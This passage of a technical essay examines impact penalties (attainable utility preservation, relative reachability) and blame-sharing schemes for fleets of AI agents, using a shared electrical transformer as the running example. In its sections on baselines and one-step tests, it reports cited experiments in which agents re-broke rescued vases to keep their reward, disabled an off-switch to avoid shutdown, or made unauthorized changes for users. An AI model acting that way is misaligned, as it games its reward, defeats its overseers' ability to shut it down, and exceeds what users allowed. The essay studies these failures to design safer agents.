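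A rough limit is enough to rule out "always move the load", because 1,000 kW would exceed any plausible limit. Precision matters much more for a policy that moves each load with probability one quarter, as the earlier simulator example showed.

### Full adoption in one neighborhood

If nobody knows the limit, the designer can concentrate the first users in one place. Suppose the company serves 100 neighborhoods, each with a thousand households and its own transformer. Giving the agent to every household in one neighborhood shows what full adoption does there with only 1,000 users, whereas giving it to a random 20% of households everywhere creates 20,000 users and reveals nothing about the limit. If the transformer burns out, the test neighborhood loses 9,000 units, compared with a loss of 900,000 if the agent were released everywhere. The people in the test neighborhood should agree to the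 risk first, and a circuit breaker could reduce it.

Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2024), in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*, study a milder version. In one of their simulations, the experimenter can treat 15% of the population. Instead of spreading the treatment evenly, the experimenter selects 40% of the population and treats up to 37.5% of that group. The estimate varies less because the curve is extrapolated to full treatment from 37.5% rather than 15%. However, connections between people inside and outside the selected group bias the estimate.

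The same bias can affect the neighborhood test. A thousand households can overload their own transformer, but they hardly affect the national electricity price. If 100,000 households would push up the price in the cheap hours and spread out their demand, as in Hirth's simulations, a test in one neighborhood will make full adoption look worse than it is. A single neighborhood may also be unrepresentative, and testing more of them gets expensive. Wager and Xu note that a platform with 200 million customers in 100 countries has an effective sample size of at most 100 if it experiments country by country.

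### What partial data can still check

A rollout to 200 households can't find a limit at 300, but it can test most of the other assumptions behind an estimate.

Data from partial adoption shows how much power each load actually draws. If the total at 20% adoption is 280 kW instead of 200 kW, each load draws 1.4 kW, and the transformer can carry only 214 loads.

Data from partial adoption can also show whether the agents choose independently. If each of the 200 agents moves its load with probability one quarter, a correlation of 0.01 between any two agents' choices raises the standard deviation of the number of loads moved each night from about 6 to nearly 11. A month of data would usually be enough to detect that difference.

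The designer can also watch how the other 800 households respond, instead of having to assume it.

Finally, the designer can run the full simulator at 5%, 10% and 20% adoption and compare its predictions with the real loads, prices and responses. A clear mismatch is a good reason to distrust the simulator's prediction for 100% adoption, but a close match is weaker evidence in its favor, because a simulator with the wrong limit, or no limit, would match these data just as well.

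## Putting the result into attainable-utility and reachability penalties

Even an accurate simulator leads to bad decisions if the designer scores its results with the wrong measure, such as electricity bills alone. Impact penalties partly protect against this mistake. They depend on what the agent, or someone else, could still achieve afterwards, so the designer doesn't have to list every possible harm in advance.

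### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility is the best expected value an agent could achieve for a given goal from its present situation. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) defines some auxiliary goals besides the agent's task and penalizes actions that change how well the agent could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, define the agent's reward as

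R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The symbols mean the following:

- s is the current state, a is the action under consideration and ∅ is doing nothing for one step.
- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task.
- n is the number of auxiliary goals.
- Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible. Later rewards count for less.
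- λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the task.

The agent never has to pursue the auxiliary goals, which can even be random. An action that changes the agent's ability to achieve many different goals will often change its ability to achieve what the designer really wanted. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases, as Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) point out in *Conservative Agency*.

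Their earlier version of the formula adds up the changes and divides the sum by the total attainable utility after doing nothing. An action that reduces the attainable utility of every auxiliary goal to zero therefore gets a penalty of exactly λ. In their tests, reaching the main goal earned a reward of 1 but ended the episode, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable, so agents with λ above 1 never reached the main goal.

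### Relative reachability

Relative reachability measures how much harder states have become to reach than they would have been under the baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from the reachability of state y from state x:

reach(x, y) = the highest expected value of g^N over all policies

Here N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, and g is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.99, each extra step lowers reachability by 1%. If g is 1, reachability is simply the probability of ever getting there. The penalty for being in state s when the baseline state is s′ is

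d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ_x max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0),

where the sum runs over all |S| states x. The agent's reward is its task reward minus a multiple of d.

The relative reachability penalty grows with the number of states the agent can no longer reach. A simpler penalty, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, gives any irreversible action the maximum penalty, so an agent that has to break one vase gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability is also close to a special case of AUP with one auxiliary goal for reaching each state, except that it counts only losses in reachability.

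### Choosing a baseline

The starting state is the obvious baseline, but using it penalizes an agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a diner. Agents with this baseline took the sushi off the belt, because the diner eating it would be irreversible.

Another possible baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This causes a different problem when the task is to rescue a vase before it falls off a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Some agents collected the reward for rescuing the vase and then put it back on the belt to break.

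The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The penalty applies to each action once, when the agent takes it. To include delayed effects, the designer extends both cases into the future, assuming the agent does nothing further. This is called an inaction rollout.

Even this can fail. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe an agent that opens its front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it later closes it. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. They therefore recommend starting the baseline at the beginning of the task. To stop agents from putting rescued vases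 back, they suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe rather than for rescuing it.

### From grid worlds to language models

In the tests by Turner and colleagues, AUP avoided the side effect in all five small grid worlds, while the original form of relative reachability failed in two. In one of the five worlds, five random auxiliary goals were enough for AUP to avoid the side effect. The 2020 study tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent can destroy fragile patterns of cells. With a single auxiliary goal, AUP earned 111% of an ordinary learning agent's reward on one task while causing 39% as many side effects. On another task, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter.

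Each of these experiments applied the penalty to one agent in a world simple enough to simulate. Later work on more complex systems has drawn on these methods, usually in altered form. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only harmful changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adapts AUP to language models by replacing each Q_i with a score from an overseer, such as a smaller model or a simple safety check. It also adjusts λ during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it slightly after a harmless one, so that the long-run rate of harm stays near a chosen target.

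That adjustment suits frequent mistakes that people can repair. It would not protect the transformer, because λ would rise only after the burnout. A designer would have to set λ in simulation, where burnouts do no damage.

Other recent work measures side effects without AUP or reachability. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and compared every change they made with a list of changes the user had authorized. The models made an unauthorized change in 15.2% of runs. This test is practical for one assistant, but it would miss the transformer problem. Each household has authorized its agent to move its load, so a thousand agents could burn out the transformer without making any unauthorized changes.

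Penalties can also make language-model agents less useful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents do favors for one another that sometimes harm an absent team. A penalty for such harm reduced the harmful share of the risky favors from 43.9% to 24.1%, but agents granted fewer favors, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. Automatic reports of errors that the agents had caused elsewhere also made favors much safer, and agents still granted them often. This fits the GovSim results, where agents often behaved better once they knew the collective consequences.

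### Replacing one agent with all of them

If all 1,000 households' agents are about to move their loads, the stepwise baseline gives each one a penalty of zero, because the other 999 will burn out the transformer anyway.

The baseline is working as intended here. Krakovna and colleagues explain in their future-task paper that it is meant to filter out effects the agent doesn't cause. That makes sense when strangers cause those effects, like the diner eating the sushi, but when copies of the same agent cause them, each copy filters out the harm done by all the others.

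The remedy is to change what all the adopters do at once, in both the policy and the baseline. No published work appears to define such a penalty, so the formulas below are a construction rather than an established method. Let s_H(π) be the state after every adopter has followed policy π for H steps, and s_H(b) the state after every adopter has refrained for H steps. Let V_i(s) be the attainable utility for goal i from state s. The universalized penalties are

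penalty_AU(π) = (1/n) × Σ_i E|V_i(s_H(π)) − V_i(s_H(b))|

penalty_RR(π) = (1/|S|) × Σ_x E max(reach(s_H(b), x) − reach(s_H(π), x), 0)

Here E is an average over simulated runs. The designer then looks for the policy that maximizes task reward per agent minus λ times the penalty. How much of the penalty to assign to each agent is a separate question.

Both runs in each pair should use the same random draws. Suppose storms cut off the power on 10% of nights, whatever the agents do, and having power is worth 10. If the two runs had independent weather, the power would be off in exactly one of them on 18% of nights, so even a policy identical to the baseline would get a penalty of 1.8.

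The designer could avoid this by averaging the attainable utilities over many runs before subtracting, but that can hide real harm. A policy that prevented every storm outage but caused as many burnouts on other nights would get a penalty of zero. Krakovna and colleagues also want to compare an agent's effects with what would have happened under the same chance events. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation, but a universalized penalty is always computed in a simulation.

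### The penalty for the transformer

Suppose the only auxiliary goal is for a household to have electricity tomorrow, which scores 10 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The transformer has two states, intact and burnt out, and the horizon is one night.

| Loads moved | Chance of burnout | Attainable-utility penalty | Reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's load | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 200 interested households' loads | 0% | 0 | 0 |
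| Each load with probability 0.29 | 23% | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| All thousand loads | 100% | 10 | 0.5 |

The reachability penalty for all thousand loads is 0.5 because a burnout makes one of the two states, "intact", unreachable. Adding other states to the simulation could change this number without changing the harm. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value.

The ordinary penalty covers only the first row. The universalized penalty distinguishes all thousand loads from the 200 that do no harm. It also applies when the designer counts only electricity bills, as long as the simulator includes the transformer and at least one auxiliary goal needs electricity.

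A large penalty still has no effect if λ is too small. Each household saves 1 unit by moving its load, so "always move the load" scores 1 − 10λ. If λ is 0.05, it scores 0.5, which is more than any safe policy can score, because at most 300 of the thousand loads can move safely. If λ is 1, moving each load with probability p scores p minus ten times the chance of a burnout, which is the expected gain from the earlier calculation, so the best p is again about 0.253.

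Values of λ don't carry over well from one problem to another. In the 2019 version of AUP, the penalty for a burnout would be 10/10 = 1, because the household loses everything it could have attained. The default λ in the 2019 experiments was 0.67, so "always move the load" would score 0.33 and beat every safe policy.

A designer who knows that a burnout harms each household by 10 units should include that harm in W. Adding the penalty as well would count the harm twice. The penalty is more useful for harms that the designer hasn't assigned a value to.

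One alternative is to rule out serious harm before considering any benefits. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) does this for an AI system that cares for others, which may pursue its own objective only within a limit on harm to them. For the transformer, the designer could reject any policy with more than a chosen chance of a burnout, however much electricity it would save.

### Why a one-step test fails

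A burnout can show up in one night, but other harms build up over many steps. For example, the lake in GovSim holds 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double, up to that limit. Suppose five fishers each want to catch 12 tons a month.

If they all do so, they take 60 tons in the first month. The remaining 40 double to 80. In the second month they take another 60, and the remaining 20 double to 40. In the third month they try to take 60 tons but there are only 40, so they take everything and nothing is left to regrow.

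Suppose only one of them actually fishes. After the catch, 88 tons remain and the lake fills up again. If the fisher repeats a one-month universalization test every month, each test starts from a full lake and predicts 80 tons.

| End of month | All five keep fishing | Prediction of a new one-month test, with one fisher really acting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 tons | 80 tons |
| 2 | 40 tons | 80 tons |
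| 3 | 0 tons | 80 tons |

The monthly test gives a penalty of only 0.01 when the auxiliary goal is a full lake, worth 1 now and 1% less for each month of waiting. If everyone stops fishing when the lake holds 80 tons, it is full again after one month, so the goal's attainable utility is 0.99 rather than 1. Over a year of monthly tests, the penalties add up to 0.12. Running the policy for three months gives a penalty of 1, because it empties the lake and an empty lake never recovers.

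Attainable utility assumes the best behavior from the next step onwards, which hides the effect of continuing a bad policy. Turner and colleagues found a similar problem with an agent that will be shut down after two steps unless it disables its off-switch. The one-step penalty for disabling the switch immediately is only 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it at the next step. The difference in attainable utility between disabling the switch and actually being shut down is 250 with the discount factor from their experiments.

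They solved this with inaction rollouts, but these would make the lake problem worse. A rollout would simulate one month of universal fishing followed by months of rest, so the lake would refill and the penalty would be zero. The designer has to simulate every adopter following the policy for the whole horizon.

The closer a policy is to the sustainable limit, the longer that horizon must be. If each fisher takes 10.1 tons instead of 12, the lake still holds 93 tons after three months but is empty after seven. A simulation of only a few months would show a small decline that looks harmless.

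The designer also has to specify what the other adopters do after the rollout ends. After one month of universal fishing, the lake recovers from 80 tons if all five fishers stop. If one stops and the other four continue, it falls to 64 tons, then 32, then zero. So the group can still attain a full lake, but a single fisher no longer can. Reporting both the group's and the individual's attainable values would show whether a policy leaves people dependent on everyone else changing their behavior.

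### Whose options to measure

AUP and relative reachability measure what the agent itself could still do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* makes the same point about attainable utility and future-task methods, and proposes protecting the people the system affects instead. In the transformer example, the difference would matter if some households had solar panels and a large battery. An agent in one of those homes could still pursue every auxiliary goal after the transformer burned out, so its own attainable utility wouldn't change.

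Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, base the agent's reward on other people's prospects. They assume that the agent has a list of value functions V, each describing how good a state would be for someone else, and a probability P(V) for each. When the agent finishes its task in state s′, it receives an extra reward of

γ × α₂ × Σ_V P(V) × V(s′)

Here γ is again a discount factor, and α₂, the "caring coefficient", sets how much the agent cares about others. In one variant, the agent considers only the value function that gives the worst result. Another variant replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so the agent loses reward for making others worse off but gains nothing for making them better off.

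In one experiment, two agents need the same key to enter a workshop. When α₂ is zero, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't finish its task, so they score −24 and −123 respectively. Once α₂ exceeds 1/90, the first agent returns the key on its way out, which lowers its score by 1 point to −25 and raises the second agent's to −33. When α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, and they score −33 and −25 respectively.

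A universalized version of this penalty could average the losses of all N households:

penalty_others(π) = (1/N) × Σ_j E max(V_j(s_H(b)) − V_j(s_H(π)), 0),

where V_j(s) is how well household j could do from state s. Suppose 100 households have batteries that make them independent of the transformer, and the other 900 lose 10 units each if it burns out. "Always move the load" then gets a penalty of 9, even when an agent in one of the 100 protected homes evaluates it.

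The average can hide serious harm to a few people. A policy that cuts off one household in a thousand gets a penalty of 0.01 if the designer uses the average loss and 10 if the designer uses the largest loss, so it makes sense to report both.

An agent that cares about others still needs to simulate what happens if every agent adopts its policy. Alamdari and colleagues assume that everyone except the learning agent follows a fixed policy, so even a caring agent would consider only the load it adds. When Rustagi and Saisubramanian adapted the method to two real robots acting at the same time, side effects occurred in 47% of states, compared with 40% when the robots didn't try to avoid them. They explain that each robot was less cautious because the penalty was shared.

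The method also needs realistic value functions for other people, and Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain them. People's gains may be on very different scales. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates a version that needs less information and rewards the agent according to which activities others can still start. A designer could list ten things people do at home, such as cooking or charging a car. If eight of them need electricity, a burnout removes eight of each household's ten options.

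### Whether gains in ability count

Relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP also penalizes gains. If a fleet of agents shared its batteries and raised every household's attainable utility from 10 to 12, AUP would penalize it as heavily as a fleet that lowered attainable utility from 10 to 8. It seems perverse to penalize a gain that goes to people.

A good reason to count gains that go to the agent is that disabling its off-switch lets it pursue almost any goal better than if it were shut down. In tests by Krakovna and colleagues that compared the agent with one that had never acted, agents disabled the switch when penalties counted only losses, but not when penalties also counted gains. Krakovna and colleagues note that counting gains can also discourage desirable changes.

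Gains in ability can matter more for a fleet than for a single agent. An agent that can switch on one 1 kW load has little power over anyone, but a thousand agents that can switch on their loads together can burn out the transformer at will. A penalty on one agent's gain in ability would miss this, because the power comes from acting together.

A reasonable compromise is to count both gains and losses in what the agents can do, but only losses in what people can do. The designer should also calculate people's losses household by household before averaging, so that gains for some don't cancel out losses for others.

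### When universal inaction is harmful

Doing nothing isn't always safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. If the penalty measures effects against that crash, spilling coffee in the car counts as no effect, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

Inaction by every agent can be dangerous even when one agent can safely stop. Suppose the household agents stagger the heat pumps in winter so that they don't all run at once. If one agent stops, its heat pump follows an ordinary thermostat and does no harm, but if all thousand stop, the heat pumps start together and the transformer burns out.

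With this baseline, attainable utility is already 0 before the designer considers a policy. "Always move the load" also leaves it at 0, so its penalty is 0. Continuing to stagger the heat pumps keeps the power on, so attainable utility is 10. AUP would therefore give the safe policy a penalty of 10 and the disastrous one no penalty. Counting only losses would remove the penalty on the safe policy but still wouldn't penalize the disastrous one.

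Krakovna and colleagues accept that a default can have bad outcomes, on the grounds that the agent doesn't cause them. That reasoning is less convincing for a designer whose product has made a thousand households depend on it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the side-effects literature uses baselines to measure impact rather than to judge performance. A small penalty means that a policy changes little relative to the baseline, so the designer still has to check that the baseline is acceptable.

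The current staggered schedule is a better baseline here. Measured against it, continuing the schedule has a penalty of 0 and "always move the load" has a penalty of 10. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly measures harm against a reference action, which an existing policy can supply. Another option, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* attributes to Kosoy, is an agent that always hands the decision to a human. For a whole fleet, that works only if enough people are available to decide. Whichever baseline the designer chooses, they should first simulate it on its own.

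### The cost of calculating attainable utility

To compute a universalized penalty, the designer has to simulate what the agents do and then work out, separately for each auxiliary goal, what someone could still achieve at the end of the simulation.

The amount of computation depends on what "someone" means. If it is a single household in a large population, the mean-field model already gives the path of everyone else's behavior. The designer can then find that household's best response by working backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary problem with one decision-maker. With four states and two actions, a year again takes 11,680 transition terms. For 30 goals, under both the policy and the baseline, the total is about 700,000, which an ordinary computer can compute almost instantly.

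If the designer instead wants to know what the whole population could achieve together, each goal becomes a mean-field control problem. For the computer network described earlier, 30 goals would require 30 tables of about 87,000 entries each.

Relative reachability becomes impractical sooner because it compares every pair of states. The household in the earlier example has 20,000 states, which makes 400 million pairs even without its neighbors. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states. In their later work, the exact version of the future-task method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version did run, but the agent using it still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the method.

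Using fewer auxiliary goals also takes less computation. In SafeLife, each AUP training run needed 8 hours on a graphics processor, and the same learning algorithm without a penalty needed 6. One goal worked better there than four or eight, which surprised Turner and colleagues. They also warn that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect distant effects. For example, a household agent whose only auxiliary goal is to keep its own car charged could miss damage to an electrical transformer in the next street. A small set of goals therefore has to cover the places and people that the fleet could affect.

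## How much of the collective effect to charge to one agent

A universalized penalty measures what the whole fleet does, but each agent controls only its own action. The designer therefore has to turn the collective harm into a charge that an agent can weigh against its own gain. In the transformer example, a burnout does 10,000 units of harm in total to the thousand households, and an agent that moves its load gains 1 unit.

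### Three possible charges

If all thousand loads move, the designer could charge each agent the full loss, an equal share of it, or that agent's marginal effect, which here is the harm that would disappear if that agent alone had not moved its load.

| Charge | Each agent pays | Total charged | Score for "always move the load" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 10,000 | 10 million | −9,999 |
| Equal share | 10 | 10,000 | −9 |
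| Marginal effect | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Agents charged the full loss or an equal share of it don't move their loads. The charge for an agent's marginal effect is 10,000 if exactly 300 others move their loads and 0 otherwise. Agents charged this way all move their loads, because the transformer burns out with or without any one of them.

Charging each agent for the full loss prevents the burnout but also stops useful actions. Suppose that moving all thousand loads only blew a fuse, a loss of 100 units. The households would be 900 units better off overall, but no agent would accept a penalty of 100 to gain 1. If each agent were charged an equal share of the loss, 0.1 units, they would all act.

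Charging each agent the full loss also makes agents too cautious when they randomize. The best common probability of moving a load is about 0.253 when each agent is charged an equal share of the loss and about 0.23 when each is charged all of it, so the households forgo about 20 units a night under the full charge.

If each agent is charged an equal share of the collective harm, the charges add up to the actual harm. When all the agents follow the same policy, each agent's score then equals the average household's result, so the policy with the best score also gives the best total across households.

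### How marginal effects add up

The marginal effects in the table add up to nothing because each one assumes that the other 999 agents have already moved. They give the right total if the agents move one after another. With U(n) again the total value when n agents act,

[U(1) − U(0)] + [U(2) − U(1)] + … + [U(N) − U(N − 1)] = U(N) − U(0),

since everything in between cancels. For the transformer, 999 steps add 1 unit each and the 301st subtracts 9,999, which gives −9,000.

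An agent usually doesn't know how many others will move. If it assigns equal probability to every number from 0 to 999, the probability that exactly 300 others move is 1/1,000. Its expected marginal harm is 10,000/1,000 = 10, the same as the equal share. Other beliefs give very different expected harms.

| Belief about the other 999 agents | Chance that exactly 300 move | Expected marginal harm | Choice |
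|---|---|---|---|
| None will move | 0 | 0 | Move |
| Each moves with probability 0.25 | 0.004% | 0.4 | Move |
| Each moves with probability 0.30 | 2.8% | 275 | Leave |
| Every number is equally likely | 0.1% | 10 | Leave |
| All will move | 0 | 0 | Move |

If the others randomize independently, marginal reasoning works well near the limit. When the others move with probability 0.253, the expected marginal harm of moving equals the gain, 1 unit. That probability is also the best common policy, so an agent has no reason to depart from it. But once the others' probability passes about 0.35, a burnout is nearly certain, so moving looks harmless again. This is the same mistake as in the pessimistic outcome model described earlier.

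### Whether ordinary expected-value reasoning is enough

Some philosophers think an agent can handle these cases without asking what would happen if everyone acted alike. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) defends this view for consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Its main example is buying a factory-farmed chicken. If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases don't affect the butcher's orders, but every 25th sale triggers another one. A customer therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer, so the expected harm is the suffering of one chicken.

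Kagan then refines the argument, because the customer's place in the queue doesn't matter. If 67 people buy chickens, the butcher orders two crates, and would still have ordered two if any one of them had stayed away. If exactly 50 people buy chickens, each of them makes the difference between one crate and two. A customer who doesn't know the day's total still has a 1 in 25 chance of being in a group of the critical size.

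If n people act and one of them triggers a harm B, Kagan puts each person's expected share of the harm at B/n. For the transformer this is 10 units, so he would reach the same verdict as someone applying universalization.

He rejects the "What if everyone did that?" test because he thinks the rightness of an act should depend on the results of that act. He objects to equal shares for a similar reason. Suppose four people are enough to save 25 lives, and a fifth can either join them or save one other person who will otherwise die. Equal shares would credit the fifth person with five lives for joining, which would seem to justify joining even though the fifth person's help saves nobody.

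The same objection applies to the transformer. If 999 agents will move their loads whatever happens, charging the last agent an equal share of 10 makes it leave its load where it is, so its household loses 1 unit and the transformer burns out anyway.

Kagan's argument requires some act to trigger the harm. He considers a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which supposedly increases the current too little for the victim to notice, and argues that such a case is impossible. A victim asked "Are you in pain?" after every switch must change their answer at some point, so at least one switch makes a noticeable difference. An impact penalty can still fail to apply to any of the steps if the designer sets it to ignore small changes. If each agent's load heats the transformer by a tenth of a degree and the penalty ignores changes below one degree, a thousand agents can heat it by 100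 degrees without any of them being penalized.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that the chance of triggering a harm is often far below 1/n. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 next month if he sold more than 18,000. One extra sale could in principle lead him to print 5,000 more shirts, but the chance that it will be the 18,001st is much smaller than 1 in 5,000. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero.

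Budolfson thinks that real supply chains contain similar buffers, such as meat that shops throw away or sell for dog food. The distance between current demand and the nearest threshold matters most, and people often know something about it. He also argues that switching off the lights in one house has almost no expected effect on how much electricity power plants produce.

Buffers are a good reason not to assume 1/n without looking at the facts, but Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) show in *Counting Your Chickens* that buffers alone don't make one purchase negligible. They cite an estimate that a million extra purchases would lead farms to raise about 760,000 more chickens. By the adding-up argument, those purchases add an average of about 0.76 chickens each. If a typical purchase resembles the others, its expected effect is also about 0.76.

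They also give an argument for cases where the effects are very uneven. Nobody knows exactly how many chickens people will buy this year, so the expected effect of one purchase averages over the flat stretches and the sudden jumps. If total consumption has a standard deviation of 10 million chickens, they calculate that one purchase causes at least 0.68 more chickens on average.

Isaacs and colleagues accept that Budolfson is right about Richard's T-shirts, because the buyer's uncertainty about sales is small compared with the distance to the threshold. In the transformer example, if an agent expects between 200 and 400 others to move, with every number equally likely, the expected harm from its own move is about 50 units. If it expects between 0 and 250 others to move, the expected harm is zero.

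*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) points out that a buffer can excuse the whole group as well as one member. If only 200 households will ever want to move their loads, and that is too few to exceed the buffer, then neither one agent nor all 200 together do any harm by acting. Individual and collective reasoning conflict only when the group is large enough to exceed the buffer.

The conflict is real for copies of one AI agent, and uncertainty doesn't resolve it. Suppose an agent knows that the other 999 run the same deterministic policy and receive the same inputs, but it hasn't yet worked out what that policy will do. Either none of the others will move or all of them will. Its marginal effect on the transformer is zero in both cases, so its expected marginal effect is zero whatever probabilities it assigns to them. Kagan accepts a similar exception. He would see no consequentialist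 objection to a customer buying the 67th chicken if the customer learned that exactly 66 other people would buy chickens that day.

An agent can therefore use expected marginal effects instead of universalization when it is very unsure how many independent agents will act, but not when it knows the others are copies. The designer decides for all the copies at once, so ordinary expected-value reasoning already gives the designer the universalized estimate of −9,000.

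### Difference rewards and prices

Engineers call a reward based on marginal effects a difference reward:

D_i = W(everyone's actions) − W(everyone's actions, with agent i removed or doing nothing)

The communication study in the opening section used a reward of this kind. Difference rewards don't always add up to the total effect. If exactly 301 loads move, each of the 301 agents could have prevented the burnout alone, so each is charged the full loss of 10,000 and the charges add up to 3.01 million. If 302 loads move, no single agent could have prevented the burnout, so the charges add up to zero.

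Economists avoid this problem by using marginal harm in mechanisms that choose everyone's actions together. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) proposes applying such mechanisms to groups of AI agents. In a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, every agent reports how much it values each possible outcome. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total value, then charges each agent the value that the others lose because it is present.

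If 200 households want their loads moved, the mechanism lets them all act and charges nothing. If all 1,000 do, it picks 300. Each of the 300 pays 1 unit, because it takes a place that another household would have valued at 1. If some households gain more than others, the 300 that would gain most get the places, and each pays what the 301st would have gained. With these payments, no agent can do better by misreporting its values.

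Ng and colleagues also discuss simpler schemes. One is a Pigouvian tax, which a central authority charges for each unit of harm. It works badly for the transformer when every household gains exactly 1 unit, because a tax of 0.99 lets all thousand loads move and a tax of 1.01 stops them all. Issuing 300 tradable permits is safer because it directly limits how many loads can move.

### Shapley values

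The Shapley value, introduced by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley in 1953, divides a total among several contributors. If the agents join one at a time, each changes the total by some amount when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible joining orders.

If all thousand households' agents join in a random order, each has a one in a thousand chance of being the 301st, so its share of the loss is 10. An agent that thinks every number of other participants is equally likely would expect to have the same marginal effect, because in a random order it is equally likely to have any number of agents ahead of it. For interchangeable agents, the Shapley value is the universalized estimate divided by N.

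The method is more useful when the agents differ. Suppose three homes share a transformer that can carry 2 kW, and a burnout costs 12 units. Home A moves a 2 kW load, while B and C move 1 kW each.

| Home | Equal share | Share by load | Marginal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

A's load pushes the total over the limit in four of the six possible orders, so A's share of the effect is two thirds. B and C share the remaining third, because A's load would have been safe without theirs.

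The number of possible orders grows extremely fast with the number of agents. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore consider Shapley values too slow to compute for problems with a few hundred agents. A designer can reduce the computation by sampling random orders or by treating agents of the same type as interchangeable.

### RECON: dividing blame among robots

The blame-assignment method that Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested on robots is called RECON, short for Reward Estimation using Counterfactual Neighbors. It has four steps:

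1. Each robot plans the best way to do its own task, ignoring side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the penalty for what the robots do together. If the penalty is within a set tolerance, the process stops.
3. The monitor divides the penalty. For each robot, it changes only the relevant features which that robot controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries, and finds the lowest joint penalty the robot could have achieved.
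4. The robots plan again with their individual penalties, still putting their tasks first.

Restricting the changes in step 3 keeps irrelevant facts, such as a robot's location, out of the calculation.

Let R be the joint penalty, R_max the largest possible penalty, and R_i the lowest penalty that robot i could have achieved alone. The blame is

blame_i = R × b_i / Σ_j b_j, where b_i = ½ × (R_max + ε + R − R_i)

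and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose R and R_max are both 10. Robot A could have cut the penalty to 4, but robot B could not have changed it. Then b is 8 for A and 5 for B, so A gets 6.2 units of blame and B gets 3.8. B pays less but still pays, even though it could do nothing.

This feature helps when all thousand household loads have moved. No agent could have prevented the burnout alone, so a difference reward penalizes nobody, while the RECON formula assigns every agent 10 units of blame. It works less well if only 400 loads move. The formula also assigns 10 units to each of the 600 agents that left their loads alone, so the blame gives agents no reason to prefer doing that. A designer could fix this by dividing the blame only among agents that moved their loads.

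Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated three settings, with five layouts of each:

- Underwater robots collect chemical samples and can damage coral if several carry samples near it.
- Kitchen robots make soup and should keep the ingredients away from garbage bins.
- Warehouse robots carry shelves through narrow corridors, as in the earlier example.

The experiments compared RECON with robots that ignored side effects, with difference rewards, and with an adapted version of the considerate reward by Alamdari and colleagues. Because robots that change their plans may cause side effects the monitor hasn't seen, the experiments also included versions of RECON that learn to predict blame in new situations. RECON and these versions had lower penalties than the other methods in all three settings when only half of the robots changed their plans.

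The table shows the planning time for 100 simulated robots and the share of states with side effects in the trial with two real robots. The last row is for the learning version trained on both real cases and the monitor's hypothetical ones.

| Method | Coral (minutes) | Kitchen (minutes) | Warehouse (minutes) | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore side effects | – | – | – | 40.3% |
| Considerate reward | 1.1 | 121 | 9.1 | 46.8% |
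| Difference reward | 2.9 | 174 | 10.0 | 38.9% |
| RECON | 4.0 | 205 | 12.4 | – |
| RECON with learning | 5.7 | 288 | 19.0 | 10.3% |

The difference reward hardly helped the real robots, although it used the same relevant features as RECON. The layout made some side effects unavoidable, and these account for part of the remaining 10.3%. Two robots are too few to show how well the method would work for a large physical fleet.

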